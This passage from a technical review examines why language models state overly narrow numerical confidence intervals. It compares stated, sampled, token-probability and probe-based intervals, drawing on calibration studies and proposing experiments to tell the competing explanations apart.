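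The theory fits newer models better. GPT-5.1's 74.6% coverage at the 90% level implies a β of 0.83, so its coverage should fall about 14 points short at the 80% level and 16 points short at the 95% level. Qin and Andriushchenko did find larger shortfalls at higher levels.

There is also some evidence that models have wider distributions than they state. Epstein and colleagues derived intervals from GPT-4o-mini's next-token probabilities, and these had much better coverage than the intervals the model stated. At the 99% level, however, they still missed 10% of the answers. Unless errors in the answer key explain most of those misses, even the wider distribution was too narrow or in the wrong place.

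The theory's main omission is that the model's distribution, F, can be in the wrong place. Claude Haiku 4.5's 95% intervals for population statistics contained the true value only 9.5% of the time. Under the theory, this would imply that each answer drew on only a tenth of F. But the model's median error was about 91% of the true value, so a misplaced F is a simpler explanation. The formula can't distinguish the two explanations, because a misplaced F lowers coverage just as a smaller β would.

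Bahaj and colleagues also experimented with joining ranges. If each range comes from a randomly placed slice of the model's distribution, joining nine of them recovers much of the full distribution. The theory then predicts coverage of roughly 80% to 90% on all three sets of questions, depending on how much the model adjusted its ranges to the requested confidence levels. The joined ranges reached 82% on the medical questions and 85% on MMLU, but only 55% on FinQA, where the model had to answer without the financial reports. The model probably assigned little probability to many of the correct FinQA answers.

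### Reasoning that settles too early

A model may also leave out some of its uncertainty as it reasons. Suppose it is estimating how many haircuts people in a city get each year. It could start from the population or from the number of hairdressers, and the two methods might give very different results. If it starts only from the population, its range may allow for doubt about how often people get haircuts but not for the chance that the method itself is inaccurate. The range will then be too narrow.

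Epstein and colleagues describe this effect in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. They define a "tunnel index" as the entropy of a model's answers before reasoning minus the average entropy after it. They expect the index to be positive, and larger when the model samples its reasoning with less randomness, but they don't measure it.

Some evidence comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In an experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model reasoned and answered, then did so again with its earlier reasoning and answer still in the conversation. After one repetition, the probability of its answer rose to nearly 100%. This may partly reflect copying, since language models readily repeat text they have just produced. In the same study, the final answer tended to have a higher probability when the reasoning mentioned it more often,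 even when the answer was wrong.

*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) also found that almost no uncertainty remained in the answer once the reasoning had reached it. Uncertainty during the reasoning was a better sign of error, but in 11 of 34 false positives on one test and 14 of 129 on another, the reasoning showed less uncertainty than it typically did for correct positive answers.

Text-only models show similar effects. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. With confidence taken from token probabilities, the error rose from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Between low and high effort, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points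 for o3-mini and by 2 for a Claude model. This selection exaggerates the harm, because any rise in confidence worsens calibration on questions a model always gets wrong but could improve it on questions the model gets right.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer a more detailed theory, in which a model's first few words commit it to a hypothesis, later words tend to agree with it, and the model takes this agreement as evidence. Their data don't support the theory's prediction that long reasoning makes calibration worse. On 47 trick questions, the calibration error of a small Llama model fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 points at every level of reasoning, which is incompatible with a calibration error of 0.015.

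The evidence from intervals doesn't favour early commitment either. If early commitment were the main cause, models that reason more should give narrower intervals that contain the answer less often. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's intervals seemed to get slightly narrower, but they contained the answer more often. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, more reasoning effort made intervals slightly wider. Models also give overly narrow intervals when they answer immediately, so commitment during written reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

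Commitment can also put a range in the wrong place without narrowing it. For example, the more capable models studied by Merrill and colleagues extrapolated past growth too far. In the strategy game's longest forecasts, the correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.42 across all models and −0.56 among those using their default reasoning.

### Imitating the ranges people write

Language models learn from human writing, and people usually give narrow ranges. One reason may be that listeners prefer them. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports an experiment in which people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. Although the researchers told them that the correct number was 159, 90% preferred the first estimate, which was wrong but more informative.

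Yaniv and Foster conclude that people trade accuracy against informativeness. People judge an error relative to the width of the range, so missing by 10 is worse for a range of 130 to 132 than for one of 120 to 140. Informativeness is also rewarded sooner, because a listener notices immediately that a range is uselessly wide but may not find out until much later that a narrow one was wrong.

This could explain why people's ranges barely respond to the requested confidence level. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) gave three groups the same 42 general-knowledge questions. One group chose ranges as if casually answering a friend, and another gave 95% confidence intervals. The 95% intervals contained the answer 43% of the time. They were only about 16% wider than the casual ranges, a difference that was not statistically significant. Asking for a specific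 confidence level widened recent models' forecast intervals by about the same amount.

People's errors also had very fat tails. If the errors had been normally distributed, intervals with 43% coverage would have needed to be about 3.5 times as wide to reach 95%, but the median participant would have needed intervals 17 times as wide.

Narrow ranges can be sensible in conversation. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are often right to give up some accuracy to be more informative. When asked what time they will arrive for dinner, people say "5:30ish", not "between 5 and 8". A commenter objects that this doesn't excuse a narrow range when the question asks for 90% confidence. The objection seems right, but a model that imitates human ranges would still copy the narrow ones people give to such questions.

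*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that language models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they do. The paper offers this as an interpretation of known overconfidence and does not test it directly.

There is some evidence that models imitate people when they choose numbers. When Michael and colleagues asked models how likely their lifespan guesses were to be right, 91.4% of the chat models' answers and 61.1% of the reasoning models' answers were multiples of 5%, as people's usually are. In a separate comparison, fewer than 1% of the probabilities the researchers computed from next-token probabilities were multiples of 5%. The rounding shows that models copy the form of human answers, but it doesn't establish that they copy the width of human ranges.

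### Too few remembered examples

*The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) offers another explanation for people's narrow ranges, one that doesn't involve listeners. In its "naive sampling model", someone who doesn't know a number recalls a few similar cases and assumes that all such cases vary as much as those few.

*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) uses the population of Burma as an example. A person remembers that Burma is in Asia and recalls the populations of, say, four other Asian countries. For a 50% interval, they take the range containing the middle half of those four values. This range is too narrow because a small sample usually varies less than the full set it comes from, and its average is usually somewhat off. With normally distributed values, the smaller variation alone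 lowers coverage from 50% to 39%, and both problems together lower it to 34%.

A range based on a few remembered values can be much too narrow. Suppose someone recalls n values and treats the range from the lowest to the highest as certain to contain an unknown value. If all n + 1 values come from the same distribution, the unknown value is equally likely to have any rank among them. It falls outside the range if it is the lowest or the highest, so the range contains it with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). That is 50% with three remembered values and 75% with seven. Reaching 90% takes 19 values, far more than most people can keep in mind.

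The model also predicts that judging a given interval is easier than producing one, because the share of a small sample that falls in a fixed interval is roughly right on average. In two experiments in *Subjective probability intervals*, overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the chance that an interval contained the answer instead of producing the interval themselves. People also seem to distrust their own intervals. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Teigen and Jørgensen found that people who had given 90% intervals later gave those intervals a much lower chance of being right, for example 50%.

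It is unclear whether the naive sampling model applies to language models. A language model can draw on far more than a handful of remembered cases, but if it lists three comparable countries in its reasoning and bases its range on them, it could make the same mistake. Michael and colleagues' lifespan test also raises doubts. In that test, language models estimated the probabilities of fixed ranges. The naive sampling model predicts that such estimates will be nearly unbiased at any width, but on average they were 25 percentage points too high for the narrowest range and 12 points too low for the widest.

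Michael and colleagues suggest a statistical explanation for this pattern. If confidence is only a noisy guide to accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Similarly, a model that varies the width of its intervals too little could make them too narrow where its errors are large and too wide where they are small. This fits Renda and colleagues' finding that, on real-world statistics, models were overconfident about company funding and underconfident about jobs.

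### Post-training and trust in its own answers

A base model has learned only to continue text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and produce answers people like. This could narrow its intervals if human raters prefer confident answers or if the training makes its answers less varied.

There is good evidence that models' answers are less varied after post-training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from the base and post-trained versions of a Qwen model. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the post-trained model's into 3.58. The researchers grouped answers by shared word pairs, so some of the base model's variety may have been only in wording. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) avoided this problem by asking for random numbers. In all 15 pairs of models that the researchers could use, the post-trained version's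 choices were less uniform. But a random number has no true value, so this result can't show whether the models became too certain about real quantities.

In a rare comparison on numerical forecasts, Merrill and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of two Llama models on simulated epidemics. Post-training made the forecast score at least ten times worse on 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. But the worse scores again seem to come from extending growth too far rather than from narrowing the range.

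Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026) tested whether models state higher confidence in an answer because it appears to be their own. They gave six open-weight models a question and an answer, placing the answer in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. When the answer was in the model's own turn, average stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions and 10 points higher on maths problems with numeric answers. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias on multiple-choice questions, with a difference of 11 points.

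The study also compared base models with post-trained ones. The table gives the average calibration error across the six pairs, calculated from each model's published results.

| How confidence was measured | Base models | Post-trained models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer options | 6 points | 22 points |
| Stated percentage for each option | 39 points | 61 points |

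Post-training made both measures worse, but the base models' stated percentages were already far off. The models therefore stated their uncertainty inaccurately even before post-training, which fits the imitation explanation.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence in answers, not the width of intervals. Their result plausibly extends to intervals, because a model that first writes a best estimate may then give it too much weight and set bounds close to it. Nobody seems to have tested whether intervals become wider when the estimate appears to come from the user.

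### Certainty as the default

Two studies looked for the causes of overconfidence inside small models. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which the answer was either certain or left open. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the reader learns only that it isn't in the white one, so the model should have expressed doubt when asked whether it was in the blue one. Across the open stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a confidence score from 1 to 5.

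The researchers then identified internal features, which are patterns of activity that push the model towards particular words. Many features active in both kinds of story supported certainty, which seemed to be the default. Doubt depended on a small set of dedicated features, and the model sounded certain when these were too weak. Strengthening 20 of them corrected 32 of the 34 errors in words, but only 1 of the 241 errors in numerical scores.

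If intervals work like the confidence scores, a model could represent its doubt internally and express it in words while still giving intervals that are too narrow. But Mazzaccara and colleagues measured confidence in answers, not interval width, and tested one small model with its reasoning mode turned off. The numerical prompt was also ambiguous, because it told the model to rate its confidence in an answer it hadn't yet given.

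In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with about three billion parameters each. They found that a small set of components, mainly in the middle and later layers, raised the confidence scores the models gave to wrong answers. Removing fewer than 1% of the connections between components eliminated about three quarters of this effect.

Suppressing ten of these components in the Llama model reduced its calibration error on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.018. The intervention may have done this by lowering confidence almost uniformly, rather than by helping the model recognise its mistakes. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, was 0.161 afterwards, and a model that is right a fifth of the time would score about the same by stating 20% confidence in every answer. Widening every interval by the same factor would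 similarly raise coverage without showing which estimates are unreliable.

### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

The most direct test of the perception tunnel would be to ask each question many times at confidence levels from 20% to 99%. With a β of 0.65, coverage should rise steadily from 13% to 64%. The two bounds should also move together from one answer to the next. If the underlying distribution is normal, the lower bound of a 90% interval should vary between about 1.8 and 0.3 standard deviations below the mean. A model that imitates typical human ranges should instead give intervals of similar width at every confidence level.

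To test for naive sampling, researchers could give a model four random values from a normal distribution and ask for a 90% interval for the next one. The correct interval extends 2.63 sample standard deviations either side of the sample mean. A model that treats the sample as the whole population would use about 1.64, and its intervals would contain the next value 76% of the time. Because the prompt supplies all the relevant data, missing knowledge could not explain the narrow interval.

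Another experiment would have a model produce 90% intervals and then, in a new conversation, estimate the probability that each one contains the answer. If it gives most of them about 50%, as Teigen and Jørgensen's participants did, it has information about its uncertainty that it doesn't use when producing ranges. Presenting half of the intervals as the model's own and half as the user's would show how much its estimates favor answers it is told are its own.

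Researchers could test for early commitment by showing the model one or both of two different ways of working out the same quantity before it gives a range. If commitment is the cause, the range should be narrow and centred on the result when the model is shown one method, and wide enough to include both results when it is shown both. Bahaj and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini its earlier ranges, but their experiment doesn't settle this because the prompt, as they describe it, left out the reasoning behind those ranges.

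A final test would be to ask the base and post-trained versions of a model the same interval questions, with worked examples to help the base model follow the format. If post-training is the main cause of the narrow intervals, the base model's intervals should be clearly wider relative to its errors. If imitation is the main cause, the base model's intervals should already be too narrow. The comparison would have to report the intervals' width and location separately, because post-training can also shift the estimates themselves.

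## Intervals from repeated samples and from token probabilities

To state an interval, a model has to turn its uncertainty into two bounds, and according to several explanations, this step is what makes the intervals too narrow. A user can avoid it by asking for a single number and measuring how much that number could have varied. They can ask the same question many times and look at the spread of the answers, or read the token probabilities the model samples from.

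### Asking many times

To build a sampled interval, a user asks a model the same question in many separate conversations, requests one number each time, and takes quantiles of the answers. For a 90% interval from 100 answers, the user discards the five lowest and the five highest, and the interval spans the rest. The prompts don't specify a confidence level. Because the same 100 answers are used for every level, a higher level can't produce a narrower interval.

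In *LLM Processes*, Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) used this method to make open-weight models predict points on a curve. The prompt listed known points, and the model filled in the value at a new one. They drew 50 samples for each new point, ignored non-numeric answers, and used the median as the estimate and the middle 95% as the interval. On 10 of 12 kinds of artificial curve, a Mixtral model gave the true values a higher probability than a Gaussian process did, which is a standard statistical method for such problems. The researchers call the model's uncertainty well calibrated, but this measure depends on both accuracy and width, so it doesn't show how often the intervals contained the truth.

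The distributions also responded to text. With the same two data points, adding to the prompt that the numbers were January temperatures in Montreal moved about half of a Llama model's distribution below zero. Still, curve-fitting is an easy case for sampled intervals, because the prompt includes known points that show how much the values vary, while a question about the length of a river includes no such information.

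*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) also applies this method to forecasting. It treats ten runs of a model as ten draws from its predicted distribution and scores them with the continuous ranked probability score. Three language models scored better than three specialised forecasting models, but only the language models could read the text accompanying each series. Their single-number forecasts were also better, so their advantage may have little to do with the spread of their samples.

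### How many samples a tail needs

Ten runs are too few for a 90% interval. The range from the lowest to the highest of ten answers contains an eleventh answer only 82% of the time, according to the (n − 1)/(n + 1) formula for remembered examples. Reaching 90% takes 19 answers, 95% takes 39, 99% takes 199, and the 99.8% level in FermiEval takes 999.

Small samples produce intervals that are too narrow even to describe the model's own distribution of answers. If a user collects 20 answers and discards the lowest and the highest, the interval includes 90% of the answers collected but only about 81% of further answers. With 50 answers, the usual formula for the middle 95% gives an interval that includes about 91% of further answers.

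How much of the model's distribution an interval covers also varies by chance. The range from the lowest to the highest of 19 sampled answers covers 90% on average, but a particular batch is typically off by six or seven percentage points. With 199 answers, a 90% interval is typically off by about two points.

These methods cost money. *PIE* (2025), which studies how to predict the quality of a model's output, counts n − 1 extra calls for a method that compares n outputs, and none for a confidence that the model states along with its answer. *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (2026), a follow-up to *LLM Processes*, used 800 samples for most methods but only 80 when sampling directly from the language model, because each of those samples cost much more.

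### Agreement is not accuracy

If a model learned an outdated figure for a city's population, it may give nearly the same figure in each of 200 answers, and the interval computed from those answers will be narrow and wrong. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) points out that the errors in such samples aren't independent, because the samples all come from the same weights and training data. Averaging the answers removes the random differences between them but leaves any error they share.

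More samples don't correct an error shared by all of a model's answers to a question. Suppose the answers to each question are normally distributed around a centre with a standard deviation of 1, and the centre misses the truth by an error that varies normally between questions. With unlimited samples, the 90% interval extends 1.645 to each side of the centre, and its coverage depends on the size of the shared error.

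| Standard deviation of the shared error | Coverage of the sampled 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 42% |

Repeated sampling doesn't ensure that the spread of the answers matches their error, so a sampled interval can be too wide as well as too narrow. The nutrition paper uses the spread only to flag items with scattered answers as unreliable, and items with consistent answers still have to pass further checks. This seems sensible, since consistent answers may all be wrong in the same way.

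*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) compares repeated sampling to multiple imputation, in which statisticians fill the gaps in a dataset several times with plausible values and analyse each completed version. They then add the variance between the versions to the average uncertainty within each version. By this analogy, repeated samples of single numbers capture the variance between answers but leave out the uncertainty within each one.

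Samples may also misrepresent a distribution that the model can describe correctly. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), a model's outputs can deviate substantially from a distribution given in the prompt, even when its reasoning suggests it understood that distribution. The way models split numbers into tokens may partly explain why they produce some numbers too often. Post-training makes answers less varied, which probably further narrows intervals calculated from samples.

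Rewording the question can bring out variation that identical prompts miss. In *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a Gemma model judged whether features of a dataset raised or lowered an outcome, and the researchers used its uncertainty about each judgement to build a prediction model. They measured that uncertainty either by how much the judgement varied across paraphrased prompts or by how evenly the token probabilities were split. Paraphrasing led to better predictions, scoring 0.714 on average against 0.661 for token probabilities (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Paraphrasing might improve sampled intervals too, but this experiment didn't involve intervals.

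### What temperature changes

Temperature sets how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Near 0, the software almost always picks the most likely token, so the answers are nearly identical and the interval shrinks toward a point. Above 1, unlikely tokens come up more often and the interval widens.

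If a model's numeric answers were normally distributed and temperature acted on each number as a unit, a temperature of T would multiply the standard deviation by √T. A temperature of 2 would then widen intervals by 41%. If 90% intervals contain the true value only 65% of the time, they need to be 1.76 times as wide, which would take a temperature of about 3.1. But temperature acts on every token, including the words of any reasoning, and models tend to write nonsense at such high settings. At ordinary settings, the effect may be small. Requeima and colleagues found that their results hardly changed with temperature.

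Epstein and colleagues describe a way to choose the sampling temperature using questions with known answers. They would sample every question at several temperatures, such as seven values from 0.2 to 1.5, and build an interval from each batch of answers. They would pick the temperature with the best average interval score, after adding a penalty for coverage below the nominal level. They did not run this experiment because of the cost. With seven temperatures and 100 samples per question, choosing a temperature for one model on FermiEval's 500 training questions would take 350,000 answers.

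Raising the temperature mostly widens intervals that already had some width, so it would also help little on questions where the model is confidently wrong. If the model gives one answer a probability of 99.9%, a temperature of 1.5 lowers this only to about 99%, and the 90% interval is still a single value.

### Pooling many stated intervals

A user can also apply repeated sampling to the bounds by asking the model for a 90% interval many times, then taking the 5% quantile of the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of the upper bounds. For a 1 − α interval, these are the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles.

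Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the right interval if their tunnel hypothesis holds, that is, if each answer draws on a random slice containing a share β of the model's full distribution F. The share I of the distribution below the slice must be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 − β. The proof takes three steps:

1. Each lower bound L satisfies F(L) = I + βα/2, so F(L) is spread evenly from βα/2 to 1 − β + βα/2.
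2. The α/2 quantile of an even spread lies a fraction α/2 of the way along it. The spread has length 1 − β, so this point is βα/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2.
3. The α/2 quantile of the lower bounds is therefore the α/2 quantile of F. The same argument with 1 − α/2 in place of α/2 works for the upper bounds.

β cancels out in the second step, so the user doesn't need to know how narrow the slices are. With a β of 0.65, for example, a single 90% interval contains 58.5% of the distribution. The lower bounds fall between its 3.25% and 38.25% quantiles, and the 5% quantile of these bounds is 3.25% + 0.05 × 35% = 5%.

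Pooling resembles taking the union of several ranges, but it has a definite confidence level. Under the hypothesis with this β, the union of 19 intervals contains 90% of the distribution on average. The union's coverage approaches 93.5% as the user adds intervals, while the pooled interval's coverage stays at 90%. As β approaches 0, each bound becomes a single random draw from F, and pooling becomes ordinary sampling.

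The method's weak point is its assumption that the slices are spread evenly across the model's distribution. If a model always drew on the middle 65%, it would give the same interval every time, and the pooled interval would still contain only 58.5% of the distribution. Pooling also recovers only the model's own distribution, which may be centered on the wrong value. Epstein and colleagues give no test results for this method, and the nearest evidence comes from the unions that Bahaj and colleagues tested.

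### Reading the next token's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a short group of digits. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the whole answer fits in one token, these probabilities amount to a distribution over answers, which can be read from a single call without sampling error.

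For FermiEval, Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to reply with only the exponent. They took the 20 most likely first tokens, kept those that were whole numbers, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. To build an interval, they added numbers to a set, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reached the nominal level. The interval ran from the smallest number in the set to the largest.

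Suppose the probabilities are as follows.

| Exponent | Probability | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The probabilities of the three most likely exponents add up to 0.92, so the 90% set is 4, 5 and 6, and the interval runs from 10⁴ to 10⁶. The 95% set must also include 9, which widens the interval to 10⁴ to 10⁹. That interval contains 10⁷ and 10⁸, even though they had no probability. At temperature 2, the first three probabilities add up to only 0.81, so even the 90% set must include 9. The temperature is applied to the recorded probabilities after the model has answered, so trying different values doesn't require running the model again and can't garble the text.

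Twenty samples from the same distribution would have about a 29% chance of containing no 9. In that case, a user relying on the samples would not learn that the model assigned some probability to 10⁹, which the token probabilities show directly.

The smallest set isn't always the best interval. The expected interval score is best when the endpoints are the 5% and 95% quantiles. In this example, the exponents up to 6 have a total probability of only 0.94, so the 95% quantile is 9. Under the model's own probabilities, the interval from 4 to 6 has an expected score of 2 + 20 × (0.06 × 3 + 0.02 × 2) = 6.4. The wider interval from 4 to 9 has a lower, and so better, expected score of 5 + 20 × 0.02 × 2 = 5.8. Choosing the most likely numbers can therefore leave out unlikely but distant values, which the score penalises heavily.

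### How GPT-4o-mini's token-probability intervals did

| Nominal level | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token-probability | Interval score, stated | Interval score, token-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.92 | 33.32 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.58 | 52.70 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.57 | 191.03 |

Epstein and colleagues found much better coverage with token probabilities at every confidence level. But at the 90% level, the token-probability intervals had worse (higher) scores than the stated ones, even though they missed the answer less than half as often. They must have been much wider, or the answers they missed must have been much further outside them. If their average width had been five powers of ten, the missed answers would have been more than nine powers of ten outside the interval on average. The same calculation gives an average distance of about three powers of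 ten for the stated intervals.

Differences between the two prompts may explain part of this. The model could reason briefly before stating an interval, while the token-probability prompt allowed only a number. Without reasoning, its estimates were probably worse and its probabilities more spread out, which would raise coverage but worsen the score. The token probabilities may therefore reflect a less informed answer, so the results don't show that GPT-4o-mini had a well-calibrated distribution when it stated its narrow intervals.

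It is also unclear how much of the coverage comes from tuning. Epstein and colleagues describe choosing one temperature on the 500 training questions and applying it to the test questions, but elsewhere they list as an advantage that the method doesn't need such questions. If the reported figures include the tuning, some of the gain comes from known answers rather than from the model's own probabilities. It is not clear either whether they counted an answer as covered only when it was in the set or whenever it was anywhere in the interval. In the example above, a true value of 10⁷ would count as covered at the 95% level only under the second rule.

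The limit of 20 tokens may help explain why coverage at the 99% level reached only 90%. Any exponent outside the list gets a probability of zero, however high the nominal level. Negative exponents could also be a problem, because a tokenizer may make the minus sign a separate token, and 10⁻³ and 10⁻³⁰ would then have the same first token.

### Numbers of several tokens

Most numbers don't fit into one token. Some models use a separate token for each digit, and *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) notes that these models split even 100 into three tokens. The probability of a number is then the product of the probabilities of its digits, each given the digits before it. For 23, this is the probability of a 2 multiplied by the probability of a 3 after a 2.

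The user also needs to know where the number ends. If a model starts its answer with "12" with probability 0.30 and then stops with probability 0.2, the probability of the answer 12 is only 0.06. The other 0.24 belongs to numbers such as 12.5, 120 and 12,000. Requeima and colleagues put an end marker after every number in the prompt so that the model would write one too. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), which measures the numbers that models choose in group dilemmas, similarly counts a single digit as the answer only if the model stops after it.

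For quantities with decimals, Requeima and colleagues divided the number line into bins. The probability that a value lies between 1.0 and 1.1 is the probability of "1", times that of a decimal point after it, times that of "0" after both. More digits give narrower bins. The resulting distribution closely matched the spread of actual samples, though they note that this isn't guaranteed.

The work grows quickly with the number of digits. A complete distribution over three-digit strings needs 111 sets of probabilities: one for the first digit, 10 for the second and 100 for the third. A user with an open-weight model can skip unlikely branches. If a commercial model answers 23, that single response can show which other digits might have followed the 2, but not which would have followed a first digit of 3. FermiEval avoids most of these problems by asking for exponents, which limits the estimates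 to whole powers of ten.

### Probabilities that users can't see

A user also needs the company to provide enough token probabilities. Epstein and colleagues could test them only on GPT-4o-mini, because the interfaces for the Claude and Grok models didn't provide enough. Reading the complete distribution generally requires an open-weight model.

A short list of tokens leaves out the tails of the distribution, which an interval is meant to measure. If the listed tokens hold 90% of the probability, they can't form a 95% interval. Rescaling their probabilities to total 100% produces one, but assumes that the missing 10% is distributed like the rest. The study of group dilemmas received the five most likely tokens at each position. Instead of rescaling, it excluded a case from analyses that need a complete distribution when the valid answers among those five held less than 90% of the probability.

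Excluding cases that fail the test is reasonable for measuring the model's choices, but it would bias a study of interval coverage. The researchers note that a model passes easily when it is almost certain but may fail when it spreads its probability over many values. The excluded cases would therefore tend to be those with the widest intervals.

### Models that reason before answering

When a model reasons before answering, the token probabilities for its answer reflect only the reasoning it happened to write, so they leave out the uncertainty about which reasoning it would write. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* found that changing a single token, sometimes just a punctuation mark, can lead a model to a very different answer.

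Suppose one line of reasoning leads to probabilities of 0.95 for 10⁵ and 0.05 for 10⁶, and another, equally likely, leads to 0.95 for 10⁷ and 0.05 for 10⁶. Each distribution alone gives a 90% interval containing a single power of ten. Averaging them gives 0.475 each for 10⁵ and 10⁷, so the interval runs from 10⁵ to 10⁷. A user can extend this to more paths by having the model reason several times and averaging the final probabilities. This gives more information than ordinary sampling, which collects one number from each path, but only if the final probabilities are still spread over more than one number.

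Some studies of confidence in single answers already read token probabilities after the reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lets the model reason and answer, then averages the ten digits that could follow "0." in its stated confidence, weighted by their probabilities. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so an 8 counts as 0.85 and a 9 as 0.95. If the model gives these two digits probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the confidence is 0.89. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses both digits of a percentage in a similar way. With a Qwen model, this ranked answers by reliability about as well as asking for the confidence repeatedly.

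The same idea might let one response replace the many needed for pooling, because the probabilities of the digits in a stated lower bound indicate which other bounds the model might have given. This may not work after a long stretch of reasoning, since the model may have settled on the bound before writing its first digit. Both studies concern right and wrong answers to questions, and neither applied the method to intervals.

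### Reading the spread from internal states

A model's internal activations may contain its distribution over the next value before it writes any digits. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested this in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* by training probes, which are small separate models that learn to predict something from a larger model's activations. They gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers, recorded the activations in its last eight layers, and sampled 100 possible next values. A probe learned to predict quantiles of those samples from the activations alone. One part of it predicted the order of magnitude, and another predicted the value relative to that magnitude.

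The table shows how many of Llama's samples fell inside the probe's 90% intervals.

| Training data and test data | Samples inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Artificial series for both | about 91% |
| Real series, with the same datasets in both | 88.5% |
| Real series, tested on datasets left out of training | 82.1% |
| Artificial series for training, real ones for the test | 67.7% |

These figures measure how well the probe predicts Llama's answers, not how often the probe's intervals contain the true value. Even a perfect probe would reproduce any overprecision in the samples, and prediction errors can add to it. Suppose Llama's sampled 90% intervals contained 65% of the true values. If the probe narrowed them by the amount that the 67.7% figure implies for a normal distribution, only about 43% of the true values would fall inside.

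The probe's main benefit is speed, since it needed only one pass through the model to estimate the next value about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 samples. But training it required millions of samples. The artificial data alone included about 66,000 series with 100 samples each. Each model also needs its own probe, and companies don't usually give users access to the activations it reads. Piskorz and colleagues only studied how models continue series, so it is still unknown whether a probe could find the uncertainty in a model's answer to a factual question.

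Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that models' activations contain much more accurate information about numbers than their written answers do. They asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. Seven models with seven or eight billion parameters answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Probes of the same models' activations were right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. Another probe recovered a number's size with a typical error of 2.3% in artificial prompts and 19% in scientific papers.

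The comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on the task, while the models were given only one worked example. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same task, the models' written answers were right 91.6% of the time on average. Much of the gap therefore came from a lack of training in using the information. The larger GPT-4.1 scored 94% without fine-tuning.

Yuchi and colleagues studied how models handle the size of numbers, not uncertainty about them. Their result makes it more plausible that a model could encode a wider distribution than it states, but it isn't evidence that one does. The models compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation, so prompts that require answers as exponents or logarithms may add errors unrelated to uncertainty.

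### The three kinds compared

No published study appears to build stated, sampled and token-probability intervals for the same quantities and check all three against the true values. FermiEval comes closest, but it lacks sampled intervals.

Studies of confidence in right-or-wrong answers have compared stated confidence, agreement among samples, and token probabilities. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), agreement among samples had lower calibration error than stated confidence or a measure based on token probabilities, and it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, for both models and on every dataset. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled probabilities and another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions. It also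 shows that which source does best can depend on how researchers measure confidence, even when the answers stay the same.

These results apply only partly to intervals. The degree of agreement among samples can show that an answer is probably wrong, but an interval also has to show how far off the answer might be. If every sample lies between 400 and 500, their spread doesn't show whether the true value could be 5,000.

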